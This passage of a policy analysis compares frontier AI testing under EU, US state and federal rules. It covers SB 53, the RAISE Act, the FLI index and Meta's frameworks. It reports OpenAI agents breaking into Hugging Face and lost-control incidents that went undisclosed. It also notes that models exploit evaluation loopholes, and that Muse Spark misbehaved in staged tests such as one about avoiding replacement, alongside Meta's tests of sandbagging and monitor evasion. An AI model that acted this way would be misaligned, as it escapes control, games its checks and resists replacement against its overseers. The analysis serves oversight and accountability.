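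The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. The White House said the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

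Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. No federal agency can fine a signatory under the accord for having no auditor on 1 January. A company could also hire an auditor by then and give it little to do, since Stan points out that the auditor's work has no deadline. The published commitments don't require companies to run any specific dangerous capability evaluation or specify a result that would stop a release.

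Short and Toffel's findings on the Clean Air Act suggest that companies keep such promises best when regulators watch them closely, and no regulator monitors this accord. It might still have legal effects, because a company that falsely and publicly claims to have met its commitments could be liable for deceiving consumers. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on that kind of claim.

### California's duty to publish a framework and follow it

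California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. By the rule of thumb used for the EU's threshold, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach California's.

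The main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definition does not depend on where a developer is based. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue must report serious incidents, but when it releases the model it has to publish only basic information, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

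A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, though it is uncertain how far European law covers such use. The developer has to review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days.

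SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
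- evaded the control of its developer or user

The narrow wording on cyberattacks does not seem to cover a model that helps a human hacker who directs the attack throughout, even though many cyber evaluations are meant to detect this kind of help.

A large developer that releases a frontier model must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information it removed. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

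SB 53 does not require any specific test, but it does require developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that promises in its framework to run a trial with human participants before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a rival that promises only a review of published research complies by doing that review. The law therefore gives developers some reason to promise less. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the rival would have to show that its literature review was a state-of-the-art evaluation, which would be very difficult.

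SB 53 limits how far a developer can exploit this. The developer's framework has to address every subject on the law's list, and anyone can see if the developer weakens a commitment. The law also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a danger or a violation, which gives some help to the people who can tell whether a test was any good. For companies that already had ambitious frameworks, SB 53 turned voluntary promises into obligations that the state can enforce.

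Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of deterrence, a year of testing cost about €12 million. Even if a fine were certain, a developer that cared only about money would skip the tests unless the state could prove about a dozen violations. A suspension like Fable 5's could cost far more than a fine. If the affected models earned $20 million a day (an invented figure), losing them for 18 days would cost $360 million.

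### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further, because it would have regulated the decision to release a model as well as documentation. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's law before she signed it in December 2025.

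The amended act uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and likewise requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 ordinarily allows 15 days. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers do not have to comply until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

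Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to hire an independent auditor. Both require it to disclose how it uses outside evaluators, but a developer that uses few of them can comply in a sentence. The two laws therefore leave the moral hazard described earlier largely unchecked. Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law aimed at frontier developers. How much it can add to the other two depends largely on whether it requires an outsider to check the developer's tests.

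| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires on testing | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Access for government testers, if the developer agrees | None in law |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Access for classified cyber tests | None in law |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ended 30 June 2026 | No test; a license for access by foreigners | Penalties under export-control law |
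| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None under the accord |
| SB 53 | In force | No named test; publish a framework, follow it and summarize results | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No named test; similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The case is the biggest American enforcement case so far, and it does not depend on SB 53's penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares.

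Bonta's allegations concern both how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public. According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, after OpenAI had ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments properly. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

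OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

SB 53 did not clearly cover the break-in. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The intrusion reportedly injured nobody and began during a cyber evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. The state might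 instead try to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, which would depend on what OpenAI promised in it. The Unfair Competition Law is more flexible, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under it.

In the suit, California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 incidents once per defendant would bring the total to $400,000. Counting each misled customer instead would bring it to $5 billion if there were a million of them. California also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged practices, and it is seeking court orders to change those practices. Such orders could affect OpenAI's testing more than a fine would.

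If California wins on the nuisance claim, a developer could be liable for running a dangerous evaluation badly even though no law required the evaluation. This could discourage ambitious tests, as in the possible European case. The deception claim instead gives a developer reason to make its practice match its statements or to make fewer statements. SB 53 limits the second option, because a large developer still has to publish its framework and a summary of its results.

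OpenAI also faces a private class action, which Duball says accuses it of breaking California's computer-fraud law in the same incident. These cases are at an early stage, and Bonta's claims remain allegations.

### The federal campaign against state laws

The Trump administration wants to reduce developers' exposure to state law. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous. In the order, the president also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

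The order singles out state rules that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the Constitution's protection of free speech, which makes laws like SB 53 an obvious target. A law that required tests but kept the results confidential might be harder to challenge on this ground. By relying on publication, California made its law less burdensome for developers but possibly easier to challenge in court.

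However, an executive order cannot override a state law without a federal statute or a court ruling. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, but that law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risks. In June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Duball wrote at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI safety.

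The campaign can influence testing even if it fails. A developer that expects a court or Congress to overturn SB 53 has less reason to hire evaluators to comply with it. But complying in the meantime would take the leading developers little extra work, since they need to do much of the same testing under European rules.

### What leading American developers face in total

Federal statute regulates Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI only lightly, but other laws also apply to them. All four sell in Europe, so Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to any model with systemic risk that they offer there. They also each have more than $500 million in revenue, so the main duties in California's SB 53 apply to their models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

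A company subject to both European and Californian law has to run serious tests for the AI Office and then tell the public something about them, though neither law alone requires it to do both.

California's law is also relevant to the contrast between Meta and Mistral. If Muse Spark was above the state's threshold, Meta had to publish a summary of its risk assessments in April 2026 whether or not it had signed the EU's code, although the law did not require a summary of more than 150 pages. If Mistral's Large 3 is below the EU's threshold, it is also far below California's, so neither law required Mistral to test it for catastrophic risks or publish any results.

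## Comparing nine developers at one moment

European, Chinese and American laws require different things of developers, but legal texts don't show which tests developers ran. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the most useful public source for comparing developers. Its summer 2026 edition grades nine of them on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The grades can be used to estimate how much of the difference between developers is associated with their home jurisdiction and how much with their ties to the safety community. The estimates are rough because nine companies are a small sample and the grades depend mostly on what developers publish.

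### How the institute graded the developers

The Future of Life Institute chose companies by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and their continued investment in advanced models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This regional rule may be why the index included Mistral for the first time, and it allows the European company to be further from the frontier than the others.

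The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies. The relevant domain here is risk assessment, which covers the tests a developer carried out on its current flagship model and leaves out its promises. It has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- the methods used to bring out everything the model can do
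- human uplift trials
- review of the developer's evaluations by independent experts
- testing by outsiders before release
- bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find ways to make the model misbehave

Reviewers graded each company on a fixed scale rather than relative to the others. An A meant comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and an F meant "no credible assessment". Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

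Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The table's "AI research" and "misalignment" categories both relate to loss of human control. The first covers tests of whether a model could automate or greatly speed up AI development, and the second covers tests for behavior such as deception or sabotage.

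| Developer and model | Home jurisdiction | EU safety chapter | Risks the developer reports testing for | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | Accepted | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | United States | Accepted | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States (parent company) | Accepted | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | C+ |
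| Meta, Muse Spark | United States | Refused | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research, misalignment | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | United States | Accepted | Biological and chemical, cyber, deception and manipulation | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | China | No public position | None | F |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | China | No public position | None | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | China | No public position | None | F |
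| Mistral, Large 3 | European Union | Accepted | None | F |

The tests vary in depth as well as number. For cyber risk, xAI reported results on Cybench and on a set of knowledge questions called WMDP. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 through 15 simulated networks, 16 times each, and had it look for flaws in widely used software. The UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the security company Irregular also tested the model. To study manipulation, Google DeepMind measured how much conversations with Gemini changed people's beliefs.

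No developer reported meeting two of the six indicators, so those two cannot account for any difference in the grades. None had run a human uplift trial on the model in the index, though Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models in a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories. None had commissioned independent experts to check its evaluations either. Illinois's SB 315 will partly fill this gap by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

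An F usually shows only that a developer published nothing, but Z.ai's F reflects an actual lack of outside testing. The company told the institute that it had commissioned none for GLM-5 before release.

Meta's D+ is harder to understand. The company reported testing for the same four kinds of risk as OpenAI, which got a C+. Meta let its model make up to 30 attempts at each Cybench exercise, tested a version without trained refusals, and brought in several outside organizations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and the biosecurity group SecureBio. On the grading scale, a D means weak elicitation and "no external review", which does not fit this record well. In its summary, the institute criticizes Meta for omitting tests of manipulation, but it lists none for OpenAI either. Bug bounties may have counted against Meta, because the evidence given to reviewers describes its program as limited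 to privacy and security problems. Elsewhere, however, the institute praises Meta for bounties that cover catastrophic risks.

### Dividing up the variance

The institute did not calculate how closely its grades follow location or community ties. The calculation below is original and uses the institute's numerical values for letter grades: 2.3 for a C+, 1.3 for a D+, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

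The nine grades add up to 8.9, an average of 0.99. The squared differences from this average add up to 9.25, which measures how far apart the grades are. The three C+ grades contribute 5.16 of this total and the four Fs contribute 3.91. Meta and xAI, which are close to the average, contribute the remaining 0.18.

Replacing each developer's grade with the average for its home jurisdiction and repeating the sum shows how much of the total goes with jurisdiction. The five American developers average 1.78, the three Chinese developers average 0, and Mistral, the only EU developer in the comparison, also scores 0. The new total is 7.04, which is 76 percent of the original 9.25. This percentage is the share of variance, the fraction of the differences between developers' scores that a grouping accounts for statistically.

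The calculation for community ties counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as strongly tied and the other six as weakly tied. A third version groups developers by both factors at once, and a fourth groups them by whether they accepted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

| Grouping | Average grade in each group | Sum of squares | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home jurisdiction | United States 1.78; China 0; EU 0 | 7.04 | 76% |
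| Community ties | Strong 2.3; weak 0.33 | 7.74 | 84% |
| Jurisdiction and ties together | Strongly tied American 2.3; other American 1.0; Chinese 0; European 0 | 9.07 | 98% |
| EU safety chapter | Accepted 1.52; not accepted 0.33 | 3.17 | 34% |

The shares for jurisdiction and ties add up to more than 100 percent because the two groupings overlap. Every strongly tied developer is American. Jurisdiction alone accounts for 76 percent, and adding ties raises the share to 98 percent, so 22 points belong only to ties. Ties alone account for 84 percent, so 14 points belong only to jurisdiction. The other 62 points could belong to either. To separate the contributions of jurisdiction and ties, a researcher would need a strongly tied developer outside the United States, and the index has none.

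With only nine developers, a random split into groups of five and four would account for 12.5 percent of the variance on average. Acceptance of the EU safety chapter accounts for 34 percent, but 15 of the 126 possible splits account for at least that much, so this is weak evidence that signing goes with testing. Mistral accepted the chapter and got an F, while Meta refused it and scored above xAI, which accepted.

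The 84 percent for ties has a different weakness, because the three developers counted as strongly tied also have the three highest grades, and no other split of the nine into three and six could produce a larger share. If a researcher had chosen the groups after looking at the grades, the result would be meaningless. There are independent reasons for the choice, since these three companies have the longest records of safety research and of supporting outside researchers, but part of the evidence for those records comes from the same index. A better test would classify ties using facts that predate any testing, such as who founded and first funded each company.

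### How much depends on single judgments

Small changes in how one classifies or grades a company move the results a long way.

| Change to the calculation | Home jurisdiction | Community ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 84% |
| Count Google DeepMind as weakly tied | 76% | 48% |
| Count Google DeepMind as British | 80% | 84% |
| Grade Meta C+ instead of D+ | 81% | 60% |
| Score each F as 0.65 instead of 0 | 56% | 93% |
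| Use the index's overall scores | 53% | 85% |

Google DeepMind is a borderline case because it has a long record of safety research but belongs to Google, whose money and top management come from outside the safety community. Moving this one company to the weakly tied group lowers the share attributed to ties from 84 to 48 percent. The part attributed only to ties falls from 22 points to 10, and the part attributed only to jurisdiction rises from 14 to 38.

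Google DeepMind's home jurisdiction is also open to argument. The companies outside China in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) are based in the United States and the United Kingdom. Treating Google DeepMind as British raises the share for jurisdiction slightly, but this means little because splitting a group can never lower that share.

If the reviewers had given Meta the same C+ as OpenAI, jurisdiction would account for more of the variance than ties. The comparison depends partly on a grade that is difficult to explain from the published evidence. Reviewers may have seen weaknesses in Meta's tests that the institute's summary leaves out, or Meta's reputation may have influenced them. The institute concedes that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

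The letter grades are also imprecise, because the institute seems to round down. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives OpenAI's score for risk assessment as 2.54, which is closer to a B- than to the C+ it received. Using 2.54 in place of 2.3 changes the shares for jurisdiction and ties by less than two points. The Fs matter more because they cover a wider range. xAI's overall score of 0.65 counts as an F, so a developer with an F for risk assessment could have scored anything from 0 to just under 0.7. If all four developers with an F had scored 0.65, they would be almost level with xAI, and jurisdiction would account for only 56 percent.

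The institute publishes overall scores to two decimal places, which avoids the rounding problem. They range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, and community ties account for 85 percent of their variance. But one indicator in the scores is support for outside safety research, which is itself a community tie, so some of this result is true by definition.

Comparing only the five American developers holds home jurisdiction constant. Their grades still range from D- to C+, and ties account for 92 percent of the variance among them. Being American cannot explain why xAI did so much worse than Anthropic. This is some of the better evidence in the index for ties as an explanation, but it covers only five companies and is also affected by how Google DeepMind is classified.

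### What the jurisdiction pattern says about law

Europe's only developer is in the lowest group on the index, whereas on a simple deterrence account developers should test more where the law is stricter. The 76 percent reflects only the lead of American developers over everyone else. Merging China and the EU into one group would not change the figure, because both average zero.

This does not show that European law failed, because European law can also apply to developers based elsewhere. If the AI Act led Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to test more, the improvement would be counted under the United States. Grouping developers by the laws that apply to them would be more informative, but outsiders rarely know which models exceed the EU's threshold.

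American law could also explain part of the American lead. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, was in force when Meta released Muse Spark, but not when xAI published its document on Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Two companies are too few to establish that the law made the difference, especially since several developers published such results long before California required it.

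Capability could also explain the pattern, since the three top-ranked developers build some of the most capable models. At the other end of the ranking, the institute kept DeepSeek in the index even though the company had no model among the ten most capable at the time of selection. Mistral has remained behind since then. In *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) reports that Large 4 scored 38 on a general index of capability, below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The institute graded an earlier Mistral model, Large 3.

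Capability probably doesn't explain everything. Meta's Muse Spark and Z.ai's GLM-5 scored almost the same on CyberGym, but only Meta treated its result as evidence about risk. Meta is American and Z.ai is Chinese, so the difference could still come from law, ties or company policy.

### The graders' own ties

The Future of Life Institute works on large-scale risks from AI, so it belongs to the safety community, as do several of its reviewers. According to the index's website, Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and David Krueger was a founding research director of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. The panel also includes academics with broader interests in machine learning and governance, and the Future of Life Institute says it selected reviewers without conflicts of interest.

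Shared standards could bias the grades even without a conflict of interest. A developer that employs people from the safety community is likely to write reports that reviewers from the same community recognize as thorough. A developer with other methods, or other ideas about which risks matter, might get less credit for equally careful work. This would inflate the share of variance in grades associated with ties to the safety community.

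However, the reviewers were hard on the developers closest to them. No developer received more than a C+ for risk assessment, and one reviewer criticized Anthropic's "minimal external footprint". The biggest gap in the table also doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, because four developers published no test for catastrophic risks. Shared standards could matter most in the choice between a D+ and a C+, and the comparison between ties and jurisdiction is sensitive to that choice.

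According to Fortune (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed poor results in the previous edition on a lack of regulation, which had let competition override safety. Low grades across the industry support that argument, but they do not clearly show whether law or ties better explain the differences between companies.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models. The objection is partly reasonable for bug bounties, because paying people to get around a model's safeguards makes less sense when any user can remove them. It is much weaker for biological tests. A developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back, so it has more reason than others to find out beforehand whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

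### SaferAI's scores for written promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a separate study that offers a partial check on these results. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, the team examined the written safety commitments of 12 companies. They took their criteria largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

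They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (safeguards), and governance. Risk identification included, for example, having a process for finding dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Risk analysis covered the level of risk a company would accept and the test results that would trigger action. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

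| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18 percent. A company that combined the best provisions from all 12 companies for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have written much better frameworks using only existing provisions. No company scored above 10 percent for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept.

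The study cannot show whether European or Chinese law improves frameworks, because it includes no company from either place. Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks but had not published them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. Without these companies, those in the study look more alike than the industry as a whole.

Location matters little within this narrower group. A split between American companies and the other three (G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver from South Korea and Cohere from Canada) accounts for 14 percent of the variance in SaferAI's scores. A random split into groups of the same sizes would account for 9 percent on average. Community ties, with the same three companies counted as strongly tied, account for 53 percent.

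Counting Google DeepMind as weakly tied raises this figure to 68 percent, but the same change nearly halved the share for ties in the institute's grades. Google DeepMind appears to test like the leaders but to promise only about as much as Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute its low score partly to wording that leaves the company discretion, such as a statement that its framework "may be updated if deemed necessary".

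G42's third place is hard to fit into a simple coding of ties because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the researchers disclose. They may have favored a document that reflected their own ideas, or help from the safety community may produce better frameworks. Either way, the calculation ignores this tie. Counting G42 as strongly tied, along with the original three, raises the share for ties from 53 to 61 percent.

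SaferAI's study offers only partial confirmation of the institute's index, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own reviewers assigned the grades. Robert Trager, who joined the institute's panel for this edition, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with SaferAI's Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos. Despite the shared evidence, the institute's reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework slightly higher than Meta's, the reverse of SaferAI's order. Both companies had published newer versions by then, so the difference may reflect changes to the frameworks rather than disagreement about the same text.

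The institute says that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The scores above are older and cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The institute's reviewers thought the replacement weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause development, so 34 percent may no longer be a fair score for Anthropic.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the same 12 companies without scoring them. Only seven commit in their policies to bringing out a model's full capabilities during tests: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

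### What published evidence misses

A company's written commitments are not a reliable guide to what it does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that reports test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing them. An early draft of the framework had also set numerical limits for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the cyber limits in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Someone who rated only the final text would not see this.

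Ratings of practice are less common, and some are no longer updated. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored developers' safety practices more broadly and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, so its score for Meta predates the Muse Spark report by more than half a year.

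Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index based on tests of the models themselves. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold up against common tricks. The index doesn't rely on what developers say, but it also doesn't measure their risk testing. A developer could train a model to refuse well without finding out what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Another might test carefully for dangerous abilities and then release the weights with weak safeguards.

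None of these ratings involved repeating the developers' evaluations to see what they missed. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Bengio and colleagues write that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so even an honestly reported score may not reflect the ability the test was meant to measure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns readers not to treat the grades as certificates of how safely a model performs in use.

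The missing evidence probably does not affect all developers equally. Confidential reports to the EU's AI Office or to Chinese regulators may describe testing that developers did because of the law but that did not count toward their grades. Companies that answered the questionnaire could also get credit for work they had not published elsewhere. The four developers with the highest grades all answered it, but of the other five, only Z.ai did.

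The index also graded one model per company, and some of those models soon became outdated. Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 and Mistral's outside testing of Large 4 came after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Either step might have earned the company more than an F, which would have changed the shares of variance.

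## How testing changed as legal deadlines passed

The institute's grades compare developers at one moment, so they reflect both a company's lasting features, such as its founders and home jurisdiction, and its response to new laws. Following the same company over time partly separates the two, because the law changes while those features stay the same.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

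The simplest way to estimate a law's effect is to compare a developer's testing before and after a legal deadline. The difference also includes the effects of anything else that changed, so a researcher would ideally subtract the change at a similar developer the law didn't cover. Suppose a covered developer reports tests for two kinds of risk before the deadline and four afterwards, while the other developer goes from one to two. The law's estimated effect is reported tests for one more kind of risk. This estimate is right only if both developers would have changed by the same amount without the law.

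No frontier developer is a good comparison for those that faced legal deadlines. Chinese companies come closest, since no published Chinese rule requires tests for catastrophic risks, but their testing was changing too. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety tests in August 2026, the month the EU gained the power to fine developers. If Z.ai did this without a legal duty, American developers might also have tested more that summer without one. But Z.ai may have had European customers in mind, so this comparison is uncertain.

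Early compliance spreads a law's effect over the months before a deadline, which makes the effect harder to detect. Launch schedules also obscure it, because developers usually publish test results when they launch a model. Developers can publish a safety framework at any time, so the timing of frameworks is better evidence of legal influence.

The table covers three legal dates and the main public documents around them. It omits anything that developers gave only to regulators.

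| Date | Change in law | What developers published or released |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | Meta: first framework |
| July 2025 | | xAI: Grok 4, without test results. Meta refuses the EU code; Mistral and xAI accept its safety chapter |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for new models | |
| August 2025 | | xAI: framework (20 August) and first model card |
| November 2025 | | xAI: test results for Grok 4.1 |
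| December 2025 | | Mistral: Large 3, without test results. Anthropic and xAI: frameworks for California's law |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic: replacement for its voluntary policy |
| April 2026 | | xAI: test results for Grok 4.20. Meta: new framework and test results for Muse Spark |
| June 2026 | | Meta: test results for Muse Spark Contemplating. xAI: framework following the EU code (30 June) |
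| July 2026 | | Meta: test results for Muse Spark 1.1 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU can impose fines | |
| August and September 2026 | | xAI: Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 |
| October 2026 | | Meta: Muse Wonder, with an evaluation report. Mistral: preview of Large 4, with outside testing under way |

The number of test reports does not rise sharply at any of the three legal dates. Meta's series of reports began in April 2026, three months after California's SB 53 took effect and four months before the EU could impose fines. The timing could reflect early compliance with EU law, late compliance with California law, or the launch of a new model.

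### Meta's path from Seoul to Muse Spark

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, and it did so a week before that summit took place in Paris in February 2025. A public promise with no penalty was enough to produce a document, so the law may not be the cause of every framework published near a legal deadline.

Meta's first framework (2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. A model reached the top tier only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, which is a strict threshold because it excludes models whose help an attacker could get elsewhere. Meta did not promise a separate safety report for each model, but said it would keep sharing information through model cards and research papers.

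Five months later Meta refused to sign the EU's code. At about the same time it began what Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. Meta replaced its framework when it launched Muse Spark, the first model from this overhaul.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, adds loss of control to the risks it covers and lowers the threshold for a serious risk. A model now reaches the "high" tier if it could "substantially contribute" to an attack. Meta also commits to publishing a preparedness report for each frontier release, though only "in a timely manner". Meta announced the Muse Spark report on 8 April, but the published report is dated 28 April.

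Under the framework, Meta's early test results determine how much further it tests. For cyber risk, it starts with simple exercises such as those in Cybench. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category, with ten attempts at each exercise, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and can stop there. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and tests the model on harder tasks. Before confirming that rating, Meta might require the model to take over a simulated company network without setting off standard alarms, or to produce a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

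The checks for loss of control also start with simpler abilities. Meta tests whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can deliberately change its performance during a test. It also gives the model a main task and a conflicting side task, to see whether it can do both without doing worse on the main one. If a model passes any of these checks, Meta gives it harder versions in which it has to evade a monitoring system.

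In its weapons tests, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models already available for download, using tasks meant to represent the main obstacles to an attack. Muse Spark scored 66.7 percent on chemical obstacles, compared with 53.3 percent for the best open model, but 50 percent on biological obstacles, compared with 56.3 percent. People need this comparison, as well as the model's own score, to judge how much danger a release adds.

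Meta published two more reports that summer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several agents at once to reason for longer, and puts it in the same risk tiers as the original. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records the first time Meta could not rule out a "high" cyber risk before safeguards. Meta also opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through a programming interface, so it evaluated the model with the extra tools and freedom those developers would have.

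| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| Cybench, one attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym, one attempt | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| CyScenarioBench, longer attack scenarios | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Refusals of dangerous biology requests | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Agentic misalignment (lower is better) | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The last row measures how often a model misbehaves, for example to avoid being replaced, when it works as an agent in a staged conflict. Meta's framework gives 50 percent as an example of the highest rate it will accept, and Muse Spark scored just below that. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the same test. A company that sets its own limits can choose ones that its next model will pass. Meta published this limit on the day it announced Muse Spark, so it may already have known the score.

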